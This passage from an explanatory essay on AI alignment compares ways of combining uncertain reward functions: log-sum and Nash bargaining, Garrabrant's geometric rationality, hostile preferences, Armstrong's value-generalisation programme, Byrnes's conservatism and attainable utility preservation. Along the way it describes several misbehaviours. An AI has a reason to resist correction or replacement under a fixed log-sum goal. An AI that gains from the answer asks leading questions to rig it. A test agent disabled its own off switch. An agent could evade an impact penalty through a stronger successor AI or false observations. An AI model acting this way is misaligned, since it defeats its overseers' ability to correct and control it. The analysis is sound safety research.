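Taking logs of the averages selects the lottery, as both people want. But the rule ranks the lottery above each of its two possible outcomes. This violates the axiom of independence, under which a preference between two options shouldn't change when both are mixed with the same chance of a third. The rule is indifferent between (9, 1) and (1, 9). Mixing each with an even chance of (1, 9) turns the first into the fair lottery and leaves the second unchanged, so the rule should be indifferent between these too, but it scores the lottery at 3.22 and (1, 9) at 2.20.

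Suppose the coin lands on (9, 1). An AI that applies the rule again will prefer a new toss to accepting the result. If every toss lowers each person's score by a tenth of a point, the AI will still toss again every time, and after ten tosses both people will be a full point worse off with nothing settled. According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the general argument for independence and its companion axioms is that agents who violate them make plainly bad choices in decisions with several stages.

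Each version of the log-sum rule satisfies one of Harsanyi's assumptions and violates another. Averaging the logs gives a collective goal that follows expected utility theory but can rank one option above another that everyone prefers. Taking the logs of the averages prevents this but violates the independence axiom.

### Garrabrant's defence of geometric averaging

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, accepts the second version and gives up the axiom. He calls the approach geometric rationality, because multiplying scores leads to a geometric average where adding them leads to an ordinary one. In his main example, Alice and Bob are a married couple deciding where to live. He gives no scores, but these fit his description:

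| City | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 |
| Boston | 1 | 4 |
| California | 1 | 10 |

Between Atlanta and Boston, the product is higher for Boston, at 4 to Atlanta's 3. Then Bob hears of a job in California that he has an 80 percent chance of getting. They will go if he gets it, but they need a plan in case he doesn't. With Boston as the fallback, Alice expects 1 and Bob expects 8.8, for a product of 8.8. With Atlanta as the fallback, Alice expects 1.4 and Bob expects 8.2, for a product of about 11.5. The possibility of California therefore reverses the couple's choice between the other two cities, because Bob's prospects are now so good that it is fair to give Alice the fallback.

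If the job falls through and the couple decide again, they will choose Boston after all. Garrabrant thinks they should keep to Atlanta. His idea of fairness covers what might have happened as well as what did, so Bob can take a loss in this world because he would have done so well in the others. An AI that kept to its plans in this way would also accept the result of the coin toss and stop paying for new tosses.

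Some readers were not persuaded. One pointed out that Bob still wants to live in Boston in the actual world, and that the couple could have done better with an insurance contract under which they go to Boston if the job falls through and Bob compensates Alice for the move. Garrabrant replied that he had chosen a large decision so that full compensation wouldn't obviously be possible. Under the plain sum, the couple doesn't have to stick to an old plan, because the sum favours Boston by 5 to 4 whatever the chances of the job were. According to *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, Roger Myerson showed in 1981 that only the utilitarian solution has a property called time independence, which concerns lotteries over bargaining problems that the parties don't yet know.

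The case for lotteries is strongest when nothing can be shared. Two equally powerful AIs might prefer merging to fighting, even though one succeeds only if at least 60 percent of the universe becomes paperclips and the other only if at least 60 percent becomes staples. If the merged AI maximised the sum of their goals, it would pursue whichever was slightly more likely to succeed, and the other AI would never agree to that. Both could accept a coin toss, but they could also toss the coin before merging and then build an ordinary maximiser of the winner's goal. That AI would satisfy independence, and the fairness would lie entirely in the procedure that chose its goal.

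Garrabrant also argues that, for any set of options where everyone can do better than zero, people's scores can be rescaled so that maximising the product, the plain sum or the lowest score selects the same option. Suppose three plans give two people scores of (10, 0), (7, 70) and (0, 100). Maximising the sum selects the third plan, while maximising the lowest score selects a lottery between the first two that gives each person an expected score of about 9.6. If the first person's scores are divided by 7 and the second's by 70, both rules select the second plan, which has the highest product on either scale. He takes this as a reason to treat Nash's solution as the default when there is no principled way to compare people's utilities, because it satisfies both utilitarian and egalitarian intuitions. But the agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the divisors 7 and 70 come from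 the plan that the product had already selected. A utilitarian with independent reasons for using other units would still disagree.

*Respecting your local preferences* applies the same approach within one person, two thirds of whom wants to save the world and one third of whom wants to play a video game. The larger part first proposes spending all the time on saving the world because it is the majority. This proposal fails, and the two parts end up bargaining.

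### People who want others harmed

Garrabrant's couple have different tastes, but neither wants the other to suffer. Thomas Cederborg objected to the moral parliament by raising the case of people who do want others to suffer. In Bostrom's original version, the delegates negotiate from a baseline of random dictatorship, in which each has some chance of deciding everything. Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note he added to the Arbital account in 2023.

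His illustration supposes that 1 percent of people truly want to create Hell for everyone else, and that Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. Let Heaven score 1, Hell −100 and an empty future zero. If the talks fail, an ordinary person can expect at best

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

That is slightly worse than an empty future. The hostile 1 percent can therefore demand all resources for their own projects in return for hurting nobody, and everyone else does better by accepting. An AI that could see through bluffs wouldn't prevent this, because these people aren't bluffing. Yudkowsky agreed that this is more than enough reason not to start from a random dictatorship.

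Hostile preferences also cause trouble for the other combining rules. Let h be the amount of harm the AI does, from 0 for none to 1 for the worst possible. Each target scores 1 − h. A fanatic, who cares about nothing else, scores h. A mild hater has other interests, which the AI has satisfied, and scores 0.9 + 0.1h. The table shows how much harm each rule selects:

| Rule | One fanatic, 99 targets | 99 fanatics, one target | 99 mild haters, one target |
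|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Log-sum | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Worst-case | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

A plain sum of utilities protects a large group from one fanatic, but it also lets the group's mild preferences outweigh severe harm to one person. Normalising makes this easier, because it counts the difference between a good life and torture the same as the difference between anyone else's best and worst outcomes. If 51 people would each gain a fiftieth of their range from one person's torture, the sum favours torture. This is a serious problem for Armstrong's practical advice to rescale utilities and add them.

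With these numbers, the log-sum rule does no harm to a single target until there are at least ten mild haters. But it always does some harm when there is a fanatic, because a world without harm gives the fanatic a score of zero, which acts as a veto. The worst-case rule best protects the target from a crowd of mild haters, but it also gives the lone fanatic by far the most. It does half the maximum harm to 99 people for the sake of one fanatic, and would do the same if there were 99 billion.

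Vetoes can also protect the weak. Arbital holds that a vegan shouldn't need to seize control of the AI to prevent cruelty to animals, since a small group that strongly opposes cruelty should be able to outweigh a majority that gains little from it. But a group that strongly demands cruelty is in the same formal position, and a designer can distinguish the two only by their zero points or the content of their preferences. The designer could set the second group's zero point well below what it gets from a harmless world, which removes its veto. Or the designer could delete preferences for other people's suffering before combining everyone's values, but would then have to decide which preferences qualify, since wanting a murderer in prison is also wanting someone to be worse off.

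Yudkowsky hoped that extrapolation would reconcile much of the disagreement between people. In one example, Fred wants to murder Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. In fact Fred hates Steve, and a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so the murder is not part of his volition. But Yudkowsky admitted that this might fail for most of humanity. If 80 percent of people extrapolated into one selfish bloc, they might vote to exclude the other 20 percent from the process, and he called this "a real possibility". He refused to rule it out with a list of inalienable rights, because he expected to get at least three out of ten wrong. The remaining safeguard was an off switch, perhaps in the hands of a "Last Judge" who could look at the predicted outcome and reject it.

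His rule that prevention needs less agreement than action would help more here than any formula in the table. Torturing someone means bringing about something specific, so it would need very broad agreement, and the target's objection would count for more than the crowd's request. But this is one of the rules he made optional two days later. It also offers less protection to people who are already suffering, because the AI would have to act to help them.

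### Agreeing on rules instead

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to the whole project of combining preferences. On their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, and some of those values may have no common measure. Someone who can't rank a career against a friendship has no single number for either, so there is no Ri to add or multiply. The preferences developers collect may also not reflect people's welfare or what is morally acceptable. For instance, developers may ask people whether an answer is harmless and then treat the judgement as an overall preference for that answer.

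They add that maximising combined preferences is computationally intractable and gives people reasons to misreport what they want. The log-sum rule is easy to exploit this way. If one of two people falsely claims to need half of all the resources just to reach a score of zero, the rule gives that person three quarters of them instead of half.

Their alternative is to align each AI system with standards that suit its social role, and have everyone affected negotiate those standards. People with very different values might still agree on what a good tutor or a good medical assistant should do. This is closer to bargaining than to adding up utilities, and Nash's solution could in principle help choose between draft rules. Requiring agreement on rules also offers some protection against hostile preferences, since few people would accept a rule that allowed an AI to torture them.

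The proposal assumes many AI systems with limited roles, and it is less useful if a single system controls most of the world's resources. It also still requires extrapolation. Before the first heart transplants, people could have agreed that a police AI should arrest anyone who deliberately stopped another person's heart. After the first transplant, they would have had to extrapolate from their values to decide whether the rule covered the surgeon.

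## Temporary rule or final goal

Armstrong never presented the log-sum rule as a finished design. The 2022 post that introduced it gives the formula only as an example, after "e.g." When he tested cautious combinations in the *Humans* game, he called worst-case rules and normalised sums "standard prudential moves" and didn't try the logarithm.

Armstrong called conservative combination a placeholder in reply to an objection from Filan. Suppose that under one candidate, it is always best for Filan's bank balance to be high. Under another, a high balance is best until the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger that keeps growing, reaches a certain length, and a low balance is best after that. Both fit all the evidence so far, but once the blockchain reaches that length they are exact opposites, so no trade between them is possible. Armstrong agreed that conservative combination doesn't really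 work for such pairs. He would give the second candidate little credence, because someone who was going to want an empty account would probably have shown some sign of it in their behaviour.

He also suggested that strange candidates would tend to cancel out, since for each one that reverses a value there is another that cares about it twice as much. This works for a plain average. If the balance is y, the scores y, −y and 2y average to 2y/3, so the AI still tries to raise the balance. Armstrong thought it might work with logarithms too, but −y has no logarithm when y is positive. Adding a constant K to that score makes the combined goal

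log(y) + log(2y) + log(K − y)

which is highest at y = 2K/3. The AI would then stop raising the balance at a point that depends on an arbitrary constant, because of a candidate that nobody believes in.

A finished rule would have to specify at least six things that the two-candidate formula leaves out or settles by default:

| Choice | What log(R1) + log(R2) assumes |
|---|---|
| Candidates | R1 and R2 are the only ones |
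| Weights | Equal |
| Zero points | Wherever each reward function happens to put them |
| Units | Irrelevant, as long as all scores are positive |
| Risk | Unspecified: the AI could average over outcomes before or after taking logarithms |
| Revision | None |

### Weights and probabilities

Suppose an agent has to maximise 0.5 × R1 + 0.5 × R2. The coefficients could be probabilities, meaning that one candidate is correct and the agent doesn't know which, or weights, meaning that people want both things equally. Armstrong points out that if the agent will never learn more about the candidates, the difference doesn't affect what it should do. An even chance between 1.5·R1 − 0.5·R2 and 1.5·R2 − 0.5·R1 would also lead to the same behaviour, because their average is the same mixture. The equivalence also holds for the log-sum rule if the agent averages the logarithms.

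It breaks down when the agent can get an answer. Say an AI has one unit of resources to divide between happy humans and videos, with R1 = x and R2 = 1 − x. It can spend everything now, or it can first ask people which candidate they mean, which uses up a tenth of the resources. The table shows the value of each choice by the AI's own standard:

| Meaning of the halves | Goal | Act now | Ask first |
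|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | Plain sum | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Fixed weights | Plain sum | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Probabilities | Log-sum | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| Fixed weights | Log-sum | −0.69 | −0.80 |

If the halves are probabilities, the AI can spend the remaining 0.9 units on the correct candidate, so asking is worthwhile as long as it uses less than half the resources. If they are fixed weights, the answer doesn't change the goal, so the AI divides the 0.9 units the same way it would have divided the full unit, and the 0.1 units used for asking are wasted.

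Asking can be worthwhile even if the answer is sometimes wrong. With the plain sum, it is worthwhile if the answer is right more than about 56 percent of the time. With the log-sum rule, the threshold is about 73 percent, because the AI already hedges without an answer and will go on hedging after an unreliable one.

This is a good reason to keep a distribution over reward functions, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues do, rather than collapse it into a fixed mixture. A fixed log-sum goal also gives the AI a strong reason to resist correction. Suppose its designers learn that people want happy humans and decide to replace the mixed goal with R1 alone. The new AI would make no videos, so R2 would be zero and the result would score minus infinity under the old goal. Losing 99 percent of the resources and splitting the rest between R1 and R2 would score higher. Planning to replace the rule later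 is therefore not enough to make it temporary, because the AI's goal has to allow for the replacement from the start.

Armstrong drew a similar contrast in his conversation with Filan. He said that many proposals for making an AI accept correction, including his own earlier methods, replace its old goal with another. He would prefer a process for extending values that looks, in retrospect, like a Bayesian agent learning about a goal it had all along.

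However, an AI that is uncertain about its goal won't necessarily ask useful questions. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains a dispute between two research groups over whether uncertainty about human preferences can keep an AI safe. In an imaginary exchange in the essay, people have built an AI that tries to satisfy their preferences instead of its own. It plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, and is unsure only about the colour. The AI would gain from asking about colours, but no answer would stop it from making paperclips. The problem of "fully updated deference" is that an AI has no further reason to defer to people once it has learned everything it expects to learn from them.

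### Questions that determine their own answers

An AI that benefits from an answer may also benefit from influencing it. Suppose a unit of resources now buys three points on videos but only one on happy humans. The AI adds up expected scores and takes whatever people reply at face value. It has three options:

- Acting now, with everything spent on videos, is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.
- A neutral question, with an even chance of either reply, is worth 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3) = 1.8.
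- A leading question that always gets the reply "videos" is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7.

The AI will ask the leading question. Armstrong calls a learning process unriggable if the agent's choice of policy can't change the expected mixture of candidates that it ends up with. He suggests repairing a riggable process by subtracting the expected mixture under the agent's actual policy and adding the expected mixture under a default policy. Take the neutral question as the default. The leading question always leads to R2, so the corrected goal is

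R2 − R2 + (0.5·R1 + 0.5·R2) = 0.5·R1 + 0.5·R2

The leading question is now worth only 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, so the AI does best by asking the neutral one. The correction removes the incentive to steer people, but someone still has to decide which question is neutral.

### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, liked Armstrong's approach and was cautiously optimistic that an AI could generate several candidates and notice when they conflict. He was much less sure what should happen next. An image classifier can show people the photographs on which its two interpretations differ. But a future AI might find a conflict between two extremely complicated concepts in its model of the world, neither of which people have a word for. Byrnes didn't know how to write code that would turn such a conflict into a question.

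One solution would be to make the AI want to find out what the person wants in the ambiguous case, so that it uses its own intelligence to work out how to explain the problem. Byrnes worries that asking the person would then no longer be a safety check on that part of the AI's motivation. The AI's idea of "what the person wants" may itself have split into what would be good for the person and what the person can be brought to say. An AI that follows the second reading will ask questions that get easy answers, and those answers won't reveal the mistake.

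Byrnes had proposed two responses to internal conflict in an earlier essay, *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs* (2020). It describes a brain-like AI that assembles each plan from many smaller ideas and predicts a reward for each idea. A plan causes conflict if it combines an idea whose predicted reward is very high with one whose predicted reward is very negative. In the trolley problem, for example, "I will save lives" and "I will directly cause a death" are parts of the same plan.

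The first response is to build caution into the way the AI adds up these predictions. Under the minimum, any one idea can rule out a plan, while under the maximum, any one idea is enough to get it accepted, and the average is in between. If every plan looks bad, the AI would do nothing by default. In the second response, the programmers pause the AI, suppress one side of the conflict and look at the resulting thought. They then rewind the AI, suppress the other side, and reinforce whichever thought they prefer.

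The second response lets people compare the two sides without relying on the AI to frame the question. But it needs tools that show the AI's thoughts in a form people understand, so it doesn't remove the later objection. Byrnes also had no method for setting the conflict detector's threshold. If it is too low, the AI can hardly do anything, and if it is too high, important conflicts go unnoticed.

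### Armstrong's programme of 2026

Armstrong has recently sought a more complete answer. *Value generalisation 2* (2026) distinguishes three ways an AI's values can extend to new situations. With naive generalisation, the AI applies its existing categories unchanged. With guided generalisation, people keep correcting it. With explicit generalisation, the AI extends its values itself and makes the extended values part of its goals. He considers only explicit generalisation sufficient for alignment, because an AI could know what people would want and still pursue something else.

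Armstrong's plan, published on 31 August 2026, divides this work into three components: recognising new situations that matter to people's values, selecting the relevant concepts, and reaching a decision, which the AI then criticises and improves, with outside feedback where possible. The first would be useful on its own, because an AI could stop whenever it met such a situation. The second should also help the AI ask questions that help people really understand the case.

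A rule for combining candidates would belong in the third component, but the plan doesn't specify one. In that component, a process that can reopen its own decisions takes the place of the logarithm.

The second and third components offer a partial reply to Byrnes. The AI would learn to choose concepts that people can follow. It would also look for signs that it had framed a question badly, so a bad framing need not decide the outcome. This helps if the AI's self-criticism can catch errors that its original decision missed. If the same faulty motivation produces both, the AI will probably approve its original decision. Outside feedback is a more independent check, but someone has to explain the situation to the people giving it.

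Armstrong accepts that this explanation can't be purely technical. He argues that "the uncoerced feedback of a reliably informed human" is a meaningful idea with no formal definition. A list of the future positions of atoms would be accurate but useless, so people need summaries, and someone has to judge what to leave out. For example, they would have to decide whether a summary should mention the suffering of insects if the AI has concluded that insects don't feel pain. Coercion is just as hard to define. People would want an AI to tell them "do this or your child dies" if it were true and there was no time to explain. But they wouldn't want the AI to cause the emergency, or to let it develop when it could have stepped in earlier.

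A small test from *Value generalisation 2* shows how much depends on the summary. In the well-known story, Plato defines man as a featherless biped, and Diogenes replies by holding up a plucked chicken. Armstrong retold the story to Claude Fable 5, a language model from Anthropic, without mentioning a chicken. In his version, a listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and argues that this fellow is small, pale and a bit stupid, so not a real human. The model recognised the resemblance to Diogenes but still concluded that the fellow was human. This is one prompt, and Armstrong designed it to mislead, so it is weak evidence of how often models make such mistakes. But people who get their information from an AI could be misled in the same way, and their feedback would then confirm the wrong answer.

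A reader asked Armstrong how anyone could verify that an AI's actions meet its moral goals. He answered that this would follow "by construction and by design". If researchers had a good theory of generalisation, which doesn't exist yet, and an algorithm that implements it, they could test, and to some extent prove, that an AI extends human values at least as well as any human would. Another reader asked what the research would look like in practice. Armstrong said he wouldn't share all the details, but that it would not consist of training a model on transcripts of people's moral reasoning. Such transcripts could help with the balancing in the third component, but he thinks recognition and selection rely on skills that people use without putting them into words.

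Armstrong is reticent partly for safety reasons. He expects a method that extends values to make AIs better at extending ordinary factual concepts too, and so more capable in general. He would therefore like to develop it early, while AIs are weaker and easier to control, preferably in a company whose ethics board owns the inventions and can block their use. One reader doubted that the research would improve capabilities much. Armstrong says that treating all these difficulties as one problem is a judgement call, and that the best test is to attempt the project.

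### Keeping options open

An AI may have to act before anyone can answer its questions. A reader of Byrnes's essay suggested that an AI whose choices all look bad might do better to keep its options open and gather information than to do nothing. Byrnes wasn't ready to trust an AI with that, though he agreed that doing nothing would eventually become a bad strategy.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, gave this idea a formula, which they call attainable utility preservation. The agent pursues one main reward function R, and the designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions R1 to Rn. For each of these, let Qi(s, a) be the total reward that the agent could collect on Ri if it took action a in situation s and did its best for Ri from then on. Later rewards count slightly less than earlier ones. Write ∅ for doing nothing. The penalty for an action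 is

penalty(s, a) = |Q1(s, a) − Q1(s, ∅)| + … + |Qn(s, a) − Qn(s, ∅)|

and the agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

where scale(s) is the sum of the Qi(s, ∅), and λ is a number that the designer sets. Roughly, a larger λ expresses a stronger suspicion that R is wrong.

Say a factory robot could score 10 on each of two auxiliary goals if it did nothing now. A shortcut earns a main reward of 1 but breaks a machine, which lowers the two scores to 4 and 9. The penalty is 6 + 1 = 7 and the scale is 20. With λ = 0.67, the shortcut is worth 1 − 0.67 × 7/20, or about 0.77. A slower route that earns 0.9 and leaves both scores at 9.9 is worth about 0.89, so the robot takes it.

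The penalty also applies to increases in the agent's ability. If people are about to switch the agent off, hiding from them would raise all its attainable scores, and a penalty on decreases alone would allow that.

The method's main attraction is that the correct reward function doesn't have to be on the list. Turner and colleagues tested it in five simple grid worlds, where an agent might push a crate irreversibly into a corner or bump into a person. They generated the auxiliary reward functions at random, using 30 as standard, but as few as five were enough to produce cautious behaviour. They take this as evidence that abilities to pursue different goals are correlated, since a broken machine hinders many projects at once.

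One version of the agent still disabled its own off switch. Compared with one step of inaction, this changed its attainable reward for staying on by only 1, because the agent could have waited and disabled the switch a step later. Compared with actually being switched off, the difference would have been 250. The researchers address this by comparing longer sequences of events.

The log-sum rule makes some humans happy now, while the penalty in attainable utility preservation keeps it possible to make them happy later. The penalty would discourage an AI from filling the universe with videos, but also from running a vast programme to make people happy, because either would greatly change what the AI could achieve. It could do better than a mixture when the candidates omit a value such as freedom, since permanently confining people would interfere with many other goals. But if the AI could unlock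 the doors whenever it liked, confining people might hardly change its abilities, and the penalty would be small. The AI also incurs no penalty for doing nothing, even when people need help.

The two methods could work together, with a mixture of the candidates as the main reward and the penalty applied until people have answered. But Armstrong's counterexample shows that the penalty has a serious weakness for a powerful AI. The formula measures only what the agent itself could achieve, so the agent could build a second, much stronger AI that pursues the main goal and deliberately keeps the first agent's abilities where they were. The new AI might be able to score 1,000 on every auxiliary goal while holding its builder to the 10 it could have scored by doing nothing. The penalty would be zero, even though far more total power would be working towards the main goal. A device that fed the agent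 false observations could have a similar effect by keeping its calculated attainable scores constant.

Armstrong argues that the formula matches the ordinary idea of power in typical situations but not in extreme ones. The AI needs to extend the concept of power itself, which is the same kind of problem as extending the concept of happiness beyond the training videos. By 2026 he had concluded that low-impact methods work to some extent, but only for very specific tasks that people set up in very specific ways.
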